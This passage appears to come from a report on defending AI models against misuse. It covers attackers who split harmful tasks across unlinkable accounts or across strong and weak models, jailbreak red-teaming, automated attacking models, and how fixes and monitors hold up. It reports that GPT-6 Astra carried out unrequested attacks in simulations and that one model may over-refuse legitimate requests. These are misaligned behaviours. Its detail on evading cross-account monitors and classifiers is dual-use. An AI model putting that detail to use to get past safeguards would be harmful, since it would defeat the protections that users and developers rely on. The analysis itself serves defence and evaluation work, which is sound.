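Unlinkable accounts are accounts that the developer cannot tell belong to the same attacker. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers one person combines. A monitor needs to examine together all the requests whose answers one person combines, but it can group only those that the service can link.

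Three new accounts might each request a different piece of a harmful task. They could belong to one attacker, who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who each need one piece for legitimate work. If the requests, timing and account details are the same in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart. More computing power or a better model would not help, because the developer has no information showing whether one person controls all three accounts.

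The monitor then has to choose between letting attacks through and blocking innocent people. Suppose 20 innocent users ask for the least commonly requested piece, and the monitor cannot tell their requests from the attacker's. To be sure of stopping the attack, it has to block all 21 requests. If it does this half the time, the attack succeeds half the time and the monitor blocks ten innocent requests on average. For an attacker who tries only once, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible success rate is:

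max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of innocent requests blocked. D is the number of innocent requests for the least requested piece of each task, added up over all the tasks. In the example, B is 10 and D is 20.

To test this, the researchers built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Together, the tasks need 365 pieces, and the researchers collected 11,393 innocent requests that provide them. They then gave one monitor perfect knowledge of which piece each request provides, and changed only how it grouped the requests. The table gives results for the task families they kept for the final evaluation.

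| How the monitor groups requests | Attacks that succeed | Innocent requests for the same pieces that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| By account, while the attacker uses new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| All users together | 0% | 22% |
| By who actually combines the answers, which no real monitor can see | 0% | 0% |

A monitor can detect a harmful task split across sessions and accounts only if it links enough of them together. If it links all users, however, it will flag many tasks that nobody is attempting, because requests from unrelated people can together look like one harmful task.

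More realistic monitors did badly under Sun and colleagues' limits, which let a monitor block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' monitor let 97.6% of attacks through, and a version of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' cross-account monitor blocked nothing. On task families not used to tune the monitors, every monitor that kept within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through.

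Some monitors work better when innocent users return under recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, because the monitor can then be stricter with newcomers. In the most favourable case, a perfectly informed monitor could stop all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same pieces of the task, compared with 17.5% when innocent users are also new.

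Retries remove most of this advantage. If each attempt at a piece has an independent chance r of getting through, an attacker who needs n pieces and can try R times for each succeeds with probability:

[1 − (1 − r)^R]^n

If a task is split into six pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor, the attacker succeeds 1.6% of the time with one attempt per piece, 83% with five and 99% with ten. Attackers can also learn from which requests the monitor blocks. In the experiments, an attacker using a standard learning algorithm, with feedback only on whether each request got through, succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The monitor gets no comparable feedback, because blocking a request doesn't show whether it came from an attacker or an innocent user.

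These results depend heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the attacker. The researchers enforced it by randomly reassigning which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker. The results show what happens if accounts cannot be linked, but not how often real attackers achieve this. The tasks were also synthetic, and the researchers had no data on how real users' requests overlap.

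The 1% limit may also be stricter than a developer needs for the most dangerous subjects. Blocking 22% of the innocent requests for the same pieces would affect only about 0.002% of all traffic if one request in 10,000 asks for any of them. A developer might accept that for specialised biology, where few people have an innocent reason to ask, but much less readily for programming, where the pieces of an attack can be everyday code.

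Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable evidence of who controls an account or a real cost for opening a new one.

### Split tasks and fraudulent accounts in real use

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets worldwide. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' summary, the attackers' own software split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive security work. Anthropic later uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that attackers already split harmful tasks this way and that a developer can detect it, though Anthropic did so only after the attack had begun.

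The best evidence on how many accounts attackers can use comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. These campaigns copied Claude's abilities instead of splitting up a harmful task, but they show how many accounts a well-funded organisation can obtain.

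The developers bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. A single prompt could look like ordinary data analysis, and the pattern appeared only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

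A later Anthropic report describes further campaigns. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes 5,380 fraudulent accounts and more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot alone. That is about 4,300 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the earlier campaigns.

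Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that some organisations create tens or hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's. He said the signs include accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and many new accounts appearing at once. He thought the practice would be very hard to stop completely, but that slowing it was worth the effort. These are Anthropic's allegations against competitors, and the accused companies did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment.

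Anthropic linked the accounts in these campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other data about the requests. This is some evidence against Sun and colleagues' worst case, since even well-funded organisations left traces. But Anthropic can only report the campaigns it finds, and these were easier to find because they were enormous. A project that needs 200 answers could send ten requests from each of 20 accounts, which would not stand out by volume.

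### Why short tests before release rarely cover this

A cross-account monitor needs past harmless conversations to set its thresholds and past suspicious ones to compare with new requests. If evaluators test a separate copy of an unreleased model, the monitor has only their conversations. It might catch the evaluators easily because nearly all the traffic is hostile, or miss them because it has no earlier conversations to compare theirs with. Neither result would show much about how the monitor performs among millions of users.

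Evaluators also tend to have few accounts, and the developer can link them because it usually supplies them. An attacker who buys accounts from a reseller has many more, and the developer does not know who owns them. To imitate that attacker, evaluators would need accounts that the monitoring team could not identify as theirs.

Many tests also score answers to individual harmful questions. For example, the top prize in OpenAI's first biology bounty required a single prompt, so someone who assembled the same information from harmless requests over several weeks would not have won it. To count such an attack as a success, an evaluator has to grade the combined result and check that the attacker could not have produced it without the model.

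Six people red-teamed Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor for two months, far longer than outside testers usually get before a release. They used 1,159 user identities in 2,985 sessions and could see how the monitor scored and grouped their requests. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups, and the researchers redesigned the monitor in response.

Before a new model is available, a developer could do part of this work by hiding simulated attacks in stored traffic from an earlier model and measuring how many the monitor finds, much as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did with public collections of conversations. Sun and colleagues recommend that such a test include innocent users who ask for the same pieces as the attacker. Without them, a monitor that blocks everyone who asks about a subject would appear to work well. Sun and colleagues also recommend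 reporting how the monitor links requests and what happens when attackers open new accounts or try again.

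## Splitting a harmful task across several models

Spreading a task over many accounts fails if one part is openly harmful, because a well-protected model will refuse that part whichever account asks. A second model with weaker safeguards may not refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the idea of combining the two models. It observed that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful work, and the easy part to a weak model that complies. This requires no jailbreak, and the strong model never produces anything harmful.

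Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that harmless answers from a single censored model can add up to something harmful. With a second model, an attacker can complete more tasks, because the parts no longer all have to look harmless.

### The formal set-up

Jones and colleagues give the attacker a set of models, M, and a yes-or-no test, w, which equals 1 when an output is what the attacker wants. At each turn n, the attacker looks at all the earlier prompts and answers, chooses a model mₙ from M and a prompt xₙ, and receives the output:

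oₙ = mₙ(xₙ)

The attacker wins if w(oₙ) = 1 and fails after N unsuccessful turns. Before a release, evaluators normally test the case where M contains only one model.

The set-up has to limit the attacker's own ability, since someone who can write malicious code unaided gains little from combining models. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly study automated misuse, where a person fixes the strategy in advance and software carries it out. The set-up is generous to the attacker in one respect, because the attacker can use w to check whether an attempt has succeeded, while a novice with plausible instructions has no such test.

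The researchers tried two ways of dividing the work. In the manual setting, a person splits the task so that the strong model produces something harmless and the weak model alters it. In the automated setting, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task.

### Success rates

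The table compares some of the pairs with each model alone. For each model alone, it gives the better of two results: doing the task directly or, where possible, splitting it and doing every part itself.

| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 0% | 50% |
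| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images, three sets of captions | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2–12% | 0–1% | 14–54% |

Llama 2 70B's rise from 3% to 43% is the strongest evidence for this argument. Mixtral gained only six percentage points on the same task with help from a much stronger model, so the benefit of combining models can be limited.

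Some of the gain in other pairs came from splitting the task, not from using two models. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models tested, wrote working hacking scripts 4% of the time when asked once and 11% of the time when it split the task and did every part itself. With Opus's help it reached 13%, which is within the margin of error of the 11% result. On the code task, Mistral and Mixtral did worse when they split the task without a stronger model's help.

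GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions. Occasional grading errors could hardly explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they matter more for a difference of six points. The combination also did better in a fourth experiment, on tweets meant to lower users' opinions of a politician, but GPT-4 simulated the users, so the result is weak evidence about persuading real people.

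### What happens as weak models improve

A simple model shows when a strong partner matters. Let h be the chance that a model completes the hard, harmless part and e the chance that it completes the easy, harmful part. The subscripts w and s stand for the weak and strong models. If the two chances are independent, the weak model succeeds alone with probability h_w × e_w. The strong model refuses the harmful part, so it never succeeds alone. Together they succeed with probability h_s × e_w, and the uplift from the strong model is:

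(h_s − h_w) × e_w

Suppose the strong model completes the hard part 90% of the time. With invented figures for three generations of weak model:

| Weak model | Hard part | Easy part | Weak alone | Together | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 40% | 2% | 36% | 34 points |
| Middle | 40% | 80% | 32% | 72% | 40 points |
| Late | 80% | 95% | 76% | 86% | 10 points |

As the weak model improves, uplift first rises because that model gets better at its own part of the task, then falls because it no longer needs much help. The attacker's overall chance of success keeps rising throughout, so a small uplift from the newest closed-weight model does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

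How much the weak model gains depends on more than its own score. Mistral and Mixtral each solved about a quarter of the code tasks unaided, but help from Opus doubled Mistral's success rate and barely raised Mixtral's. In terms of the simple model, Mixtral probably struggled with the harmful edit rather than the programming.

Jones and colleagues conclude that combinations get more dangerous as either model improves, but their results don't always fit this pattern. The smaller Llama 2 7B did better in combination than the 13B version. Haiku raised Llama 2 70B's success rate to 39%, nearly as high as Opus did, so even a developer's cheapest model may provide most of the help.

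### Newer models and harder tasks

Splitting a task across models fails when the hard part is itself harmful, because the strong model refuses it. This is most likely to happen in biology, since developers have concentrated their safeguards there and much of the difficulty lies in specialised knowledge.

A later test by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, which used biology questions, only partly supports this objection. GPT-5 answered 48% of the smaller questions the attacker asked it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%, so many of the splits failed. Even so, the attacker got about half of the original questions right with GPT-5's help. The uplift was smaller than that score suggests, because the weak model alone scored close to random guessing, which is well above zero on a multiple-choice test.

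Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained the weak model to write better sub-questions, which raised the success rate with o3 from 52% to 69%. The weak model still lacked the knowledge to answer the original questions. An evaluator who uses an untrained weak model may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the same two models.

Combining models matters more as jailbreaks get harder. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the Claude models and acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that decomposition worked far better with GPT-5 than any jailbreak they tried. The compliant partner can also be a closed-weight model, since FAR.AI found that some of these cost far less to jailbreak than others.

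### Several models in real operations

Developers' reports confirm that attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly bans attackers who do this. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. A Chinese-language group used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of this work with DeepSeek.

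In another case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests but supplied ordinary pieces of code, which the developer probably assembled elsewhere. This resembles the division of work Jones and colleagues described, although OpenAI cannot verify what happens outside its platform and did not establish that a second model did the rest. The company found no evidence that its models had given these groups abilities they could not have obtained from public sources, so these cases do not yet clearly show the uplift measured in the laboratory.

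Attackers also switch between models without combining them. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco's Talos security group collected from attackers' computers. One attacker gave up on a strong, restricted model and moved to an uncensored one that was good enough to complete the task. The first model's safeguards worked, but they made little difference to the outcome. Most of the attackers Talos observed did not need to switch, because the models they were using complied.

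### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker who combines models needs the strong one for every new task, but training the weaker one could remove that dependence. *AI safety at the frontier* and the paper it summarises report that an open-weight model can get better at harmful work in a neighbouring field after training on harmless answers from a safeguarded model.

The paper, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), measured this in hazardous chemistry. Its main result is the share of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model that training closed:

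share of gap recovered = (trained score − original score) / (leading model's score − original score)

If the open model scored 20 before training and the leading model scored 70, for example, recovering 40% of the gap would bring the open model to 40. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), the results depended heavily on where the training material came from:

| Source of the training material | Share of gap recovered |
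|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a neighbouring field | About 39% |
| Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71% |
| More distant scientific fields | Less than 18% |
| Chemistry textbooks or the open model's own answers | Very little |

The gain also grew with the amount of training data. The weak result from textbooks suggests that the leading model contributed something beyond information that was already easy to find.

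Safeguards still helped. Training on the safeguarded model's harmless answers produced about 34% less improvement than training on directly harmful material. But moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus made a larger difference, so using the newer model more than made up for the loss.

The evidence covers only eight tasks in one field. The percentages also compare models with each other, so recovering 71% of a gap does not mean that a novice becomes 71% as dangerous as an expert, or that the trained model is good enough to make a difference outside a test.

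The strong model's developer has its best chance to stop the attacker while the attacker is collecting answers, because banning accounts or changing a classifier can't prevent the use of an open model that has already been trained on them. Large collections should be easier to notice, but developers may not notice them quickly. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The alleged aim was to copy Claude's general abilities, not to cause harm. An attacker interested in one narrow field would presumably need far fewer exchanges.

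### What a combined test would need

An evaluator who tested Claude 3 Opus alone on Jones and colleagues' code tasks would have recorded a success rate of 0%. That result would have been correct, but it would not have measured how much Opus helped an attacker who also had Mistral 7B, or a weak model released the following month. To measure this, evaluators need to compare what attackers can do with and without the model being tested, and repeat the comparison as other models are released.

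Evaluators first need a reference set of weaker models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, uses open and proprietary models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all available before the end of January 2026. For testing models in combination, the set should include models from several developers and not just the highest scorers, because Mistral gained much more from Opus than the equally capable Mixtral did.

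The baseline is the best that an attacker can do without the new model. For a new strong model S and a reference set of weak models W, the uplift is:

uplift = highest success rate of S with any W − highest success rate without S

The best pair, Mistral and Opus, succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 25% for Mixtral, the best weak model alone. So across the five weak models, Opus added about 24 points. Comparing each pair with its own weak model is less strict. By that measure, Opus added 40 points to Llama 2 70B, raising its success rate from 3% to 43%, but an attacker could have used Mixtral alone.

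The baseline also has to include other strong models already on the market. If Haiku had already been available, an attacker could have paired it with Mistral and reached 42%, so Opus would have added only eight points. If Opus had come first, Haiku would have added nothing. Evaluators should therefore publish the combined success rate as well as the uplift, because the combined rate can keep rising even when each new model adds little.

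Both sides of the comparison need the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same chance to split the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that tests with people compare a group with access to the model to a control group without it. In a combined test, both groups should have the internet and the reference models, but only the treatment group should have the new model. Otherwise the trial measures the benefit of using any AI instead of the benefit of adding the new model.

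Choosing tasks is also difficult. As in Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' test, they have to be tasks that weak models can't do and that strong models could do but refuse. Many existing tests fail one of these requirements. Claude Sonnet models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one widely used misuse dataset without refusing, so evaluators could not use it to tell whether an attacker had got past a refusal.

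Few tasks meet all three conditions, which limits what the test can detect. With 50 questions and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about ten percentage points, so an uplift of ten points could easily be due to chance. With 300 tasks, as in Jones and colleagues' code experiment, the standard error is about four points. Evaluators who try many pairs should choose the best pair on one set of tasks and measure its success on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

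The work of testing combinations grows quickly with the number of models an attacker can use together. One new strong model and 20 reference models make 20 pairs, but 190 groups of three if the attacker can use two weak models at once. Jones and colleagues' code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, and they considered it too expensive to have experts grade them all. A team with a few working days before release could not check that many by hand, though it could prepare the tasks and baselines in advance.

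Weak models keep improving after the test, so evaluators should repeat it when a new open model clearly outperforms the reference set. In the manual setting, the strong model finishes its harmless part before the weak model starts, so evaluators can store that work and give it to each new weak model. In the automated setting, the weak model chooses what to ask the strong model, so evaluators have to run the whole test again. In both settings, they need new tasks once weak models can do the old ones alone.

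A useful certificate would therefore include its date, the reference models and methods, and the measured uplift with its margin of error, rather than just the word "safe".

### The cost of blocking harmless work

If a combined test shows a large uplift, the developer has few good ways to respond. In the code experiment, the strong model received an ordinary programming question that did not mention the security flaw. A developer who blocked such questions would mostly block programmers with no bad intentions.

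OpenAI describes the same problem in real misuse, where attackers ask for help translating text, modifying code or building a website. The company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. But an attacker who asks only for ordinary help and does the harmful work on a private computer may not leave a recognisable pattern. Biasini considers supporting legitimate security work without helping attackers to be the central challenge for safeguards.

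Narrower restrictions are more practical in specialised fields. In the training experiment, distant sciences produced only a small gain, which suggests that a developer could reduce the risk without restricting all of chemistry. But the neighbouring field was also harmless, and restricting it would burden the chemists who work in it. Vetting could give some of them access, but it would cause delays and reduce their privacy.

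A restriction by one developer also achieves less if a competitor's model answers the same harmless question. The restriction is still just as much of a burden on users, but the attacker only has to switch to the competitor's model.

### Who could act

No single company sees the whole task. The strong model's developer sees only the harmless requests, and the weak model's developer may see nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. Both developers can truthfully say that their model did not do the harmful task alone.

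Developers can share some of what they know. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group OpenAI had banned the year before, and said that Anthropic's detailed report made this possible. OpenAI publishes its findings partly because attackers use different models at different stages, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Sharing works best for groups that somebody has already identified. Developers can't reasonably exchange every harmless request to look for parts of the same attack, because most of those requests come from innocent customers.

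Security companies can sometimes see more. Talos saw an attacker change models because it had logs from the attacker's own computer, where several developers' tools leave records. Security companies usually get such evidence after the damage has started, but evaluators could use it to learn which combinations of models attackers use.

Developers of open-weight models have reason to test them together with other models before release, because they cannot take a model back. A new open model that poses little risk alone might still increase the danger from a closed-weight model that has been on sale for a year. The open model's developer can test the pair through the closed model's ordinary interface, if the terms of use or an agreement between the companies allow it.

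Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are better placed to maintain the reference set because they already test models from several companies and have less reason to blame a competitor's model for the result. They could repeat the test after an important open release and tell every affected developer what had changed. However, they would need continuing access to the closed-weight models, not just a few days of access before each launch.

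Responsibility is still divided among several groups. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists interdependencies between risks as an unsolved problem in risk modeling and assigns it to developers' safety teams, outside researchers and experts in the relevant fields. None of these groups can require two competing companies to test their models together, so joint tests will depend on voluntary agreements unless a regulator asks for them.

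## Advantages that developers and evaluators hold over attackers

Attackers have more people and more time than evaluators, but they work from outside. The developer can record and block their requests and close their accounts. Evaluators often see parts of the safeguards that customers can't, and the developer can change those safeguards at any time. Most of these advantages shrink if nobody tells the developer that a jailbreak exists.

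### What evaluators can see

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing by AISI. AISI had grey-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it knew part of how the safeguards worked. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. It also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each request. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed exploits.

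By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the access that AISI and the private companies testing the model had. It says this access let the companies probe weak points "far more systematically" than an ordinary account would, but does not estimate how much longer the same search would take without that access.

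Seeing which layer blocked a request could save a tester many attempts. Suppose a request must get past three layers, and one wording in ten gets past each layer, independently of the others. A tester who sees which layer blocked a request, and can keep the parts that work, can solve the layers one at a time in about 30 attempts, while someone who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about 1,000. The real advantage is probably smaller because customers get some feedback too. For example, Anthropic notifies users when its classifiers block a request to Fable 5.

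Attackers could still find these jailbreaks even if AISI had a 33-fold advantage. If AISI needed five hours to find one, an outsider would need about 167 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work for one person or an evening's work for 50 people who divide the search.

A test that finds no jailbreaks is also more informative when testers have privileged access, because they can test more in each hour. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra with feedback from each stage of the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unblock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task. OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked, so outsiders cannot use this result to calculate an upper limit on the jailbreak rate.

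OpenAI's own team found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added safeguards against them. Much of the team's work used the internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. This extra access may explain why the team found jailbreaks when the outside organisations didn't, though they may also have found similar ones that fell short of the criteria.

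Some evaluators can switch safeguards off. AISI disabled Astra's cyber classifiers for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. In fully simulated tests, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Such a test can show a developer what its classifiers have to stop, while an attacker using the released product can only guess.

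### Automated searches by developers

Developers can also outspend most attackers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 models and their safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, which a state could afford but a hobbyist could not.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off but 10.0% with the safeguards on, because the jailbreak had to get past them across hundreds of interactions with software tools.

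Long tasks favour the defender. If a task takes 200 steps and each step has an independent 1.1% chance of triggering a block, only about one attempt in nine gets through, which is close to what OpenAI measured. A monitor that misses nearly every step can therefore still stop most long tasks, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who needs only one short answer.

The hours spent on a search are a poor guide to how thorough it was. OpenAI reports using 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. It also says that newer attacking models such as GPT-Red find more with the same computing.

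These attacking models also produce training data, which may be the more lasting advantage. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks written by other models, then tested it on prompts designed to jailbreak older GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not contributed to the training. On the prompts about severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the time.

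The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were chosen to defeat its predecessors. But the cheapest model in the new family, GPT-6 Luna, also refused 73.0% of them, so the improvement doesn't depend on having the most capable model. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

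The success of an automated attack also depends on how capable the attacking model is compared with its target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured this in more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models and 29 targets. The attacking model wrote a prompt, read the target's answer and tried again, up to 25 times for each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects.

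An attacking model's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any one target, attacks worked well while the attacker was at least as capable, and success fell quickly once the target was ahead. The researchers fitted a curve for each target:

logit(success rate) = α + β × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score))

Here logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and α and β are constants for that target. Suppose α is 0 and β is 2, which are invented values. An attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the strongest attacker in the study, succeeds half the time against a target that also scores 62%, but only about 8% of the time against a target that scores 85%. Once attackers have a model that also scores 85%, they again succeed half the time against that target.

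Releasing the new model does not immediately give attackers an equally capable model to attack it with, because most models refuse to help with jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from their attacking models by training them on about 1,500 harmful examples, which was possible because those models were open-weight. An attacker with an ordinary account can't retrain a closed-weight model this way and would have to jailbreak it before it would help to jailbreak itself. The developer can use a version without refusals before anyone outside has access.

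The developer's lead therefore lasts roughly until someone releases an open-weight model of similar capability. It may end sooner, since the developer's model might help attackers write ordinary parts of their attack software if the requests don't look suspicious. After the open-weight release, the developer's model gets easier to break each time attackers upgrade, unless the developer keeps improving its safeguards. A robustness result from launch week therefore goes out of date even if the product stays the same.

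Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. AISI's results a year later don't fit this forecast well, because its testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, although they had privileged access. A benchmark of academic questions is also a crude measure of a person's skill at breaking models. Even among the attacking models, scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering.

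Panfilov and colleagues found that capability accounts for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets are (R² = 0.83), after excluding four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their scores suggested. However, AISI's comparison of models in a public attack competition found only about 10%.

Part of the explanation is probably that Panfilov and colleagues tested small, weak models as well as leading ones, and the influence of capability is easier to see across a wide range. AISI also relied on human attackers, whose abilities didn't depend on a model's benchmark score. AISI's figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between two leading models of similar capability. The Llama exceptions support this, since Panfilov and colleagues attribute them to heavy safety training.

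The capability gap may also matter less where classifiers provide most of the protection. A classifier is usually smaller than the model it protects, so an attacking model can be weaker than its target but more capable than the classifier. Franco's automated search ran on freely available models and still got harmful answers from Fable 5 about 5% of the time.

### Control over accounts and access

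After release, the developer can act on an account's behavior over time. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set level of biological, chemical or cyber risk may go to a more thorough automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cyber features, or suspend or ban the account. The steps short of a ban are useful because many of the people flagged are innocent, and tighter restrictions harm them less than a ban would.

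Many people use the model through another company's product, where OpenAI sees one customer instead of thousands of users. That company can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. The identifier is optional, however, and a reseller of fraudulent accounts has no reason to supply accurate ones.

Stored conversations also let a developer check how far a newly reported jailbreak has already spread. A developer that keeps conversations for 30 days can search only those 30 days for the technique. Longer retention would help investigators but reduce everyone else's privacy. Cross-account monitoring also requires stored conversations.

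Identity checks let developers apply different safeguards to different users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified individuals and organisations more help with defensive work, and a separate programme for biology covers organisations only. Neither programme removes monitoring or allows the most dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI planned to restrict advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a group of testers at first and widen access later.

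Vetting makes strict safeguards easier to maintain because some of the people they obstruct can get access through vetting instead. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests they refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, according to OpenAI. However, vetted accounts are attractive to thieves, and OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to turn on extra account security for its most capable models.

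A developer can also start with strict safeguards and relax them later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate medicine from weapons work. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked outside experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Attackers faced the strictest version on launch day, and only later a less strict one with more room for error.

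### How quickly fixes arrive and how long they last

The case for fixing jailbreaks after release goes back at least to *Rapid Response* (2024), which proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a system that nobody can break. The most successful method generated many similar jailbreaks from each example and retrained a classifier on them. This substantially reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and unfamiliar variants, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The experiment used a fixed benchmark, so it did not test whether attackers could study the new classifier and find a way around it.

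Recent fixes by OpenAI cut the success rate of its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym from 10.0% to zero. But AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds and found new universal jailbreaks every time. OpenAI's improvements between rounds blocked the jailbreaks AISI had reported but did not make new ones hard to find.

Outsiders can't always check a fix. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. In June 2026, Anthropic promised that when it builds safeguards in response to significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government for independent testing, which would help if it happens routinely.

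OpenAI tested Astra with cyber jailbreaks that people had reported against earlier systems, and with systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This is some evidence that fixes can carry over to a new model and cover more than the exact wording of the original attacks. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they don't measure how long an attacker would need to find a different attack.

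How much a fix achieves depends on how soon the attacker can replace what it blocked. Suppose an attacker searches for S days, uses the resulting jailbreak for D days until the developer blocks it, and then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

D / (S + D)

| Time to find each jailbreak | Blocked after 2 days | Blocked after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 67% | 97% |
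| 10 days | 17% | 75% |
| 50 days | 4% | 38% |

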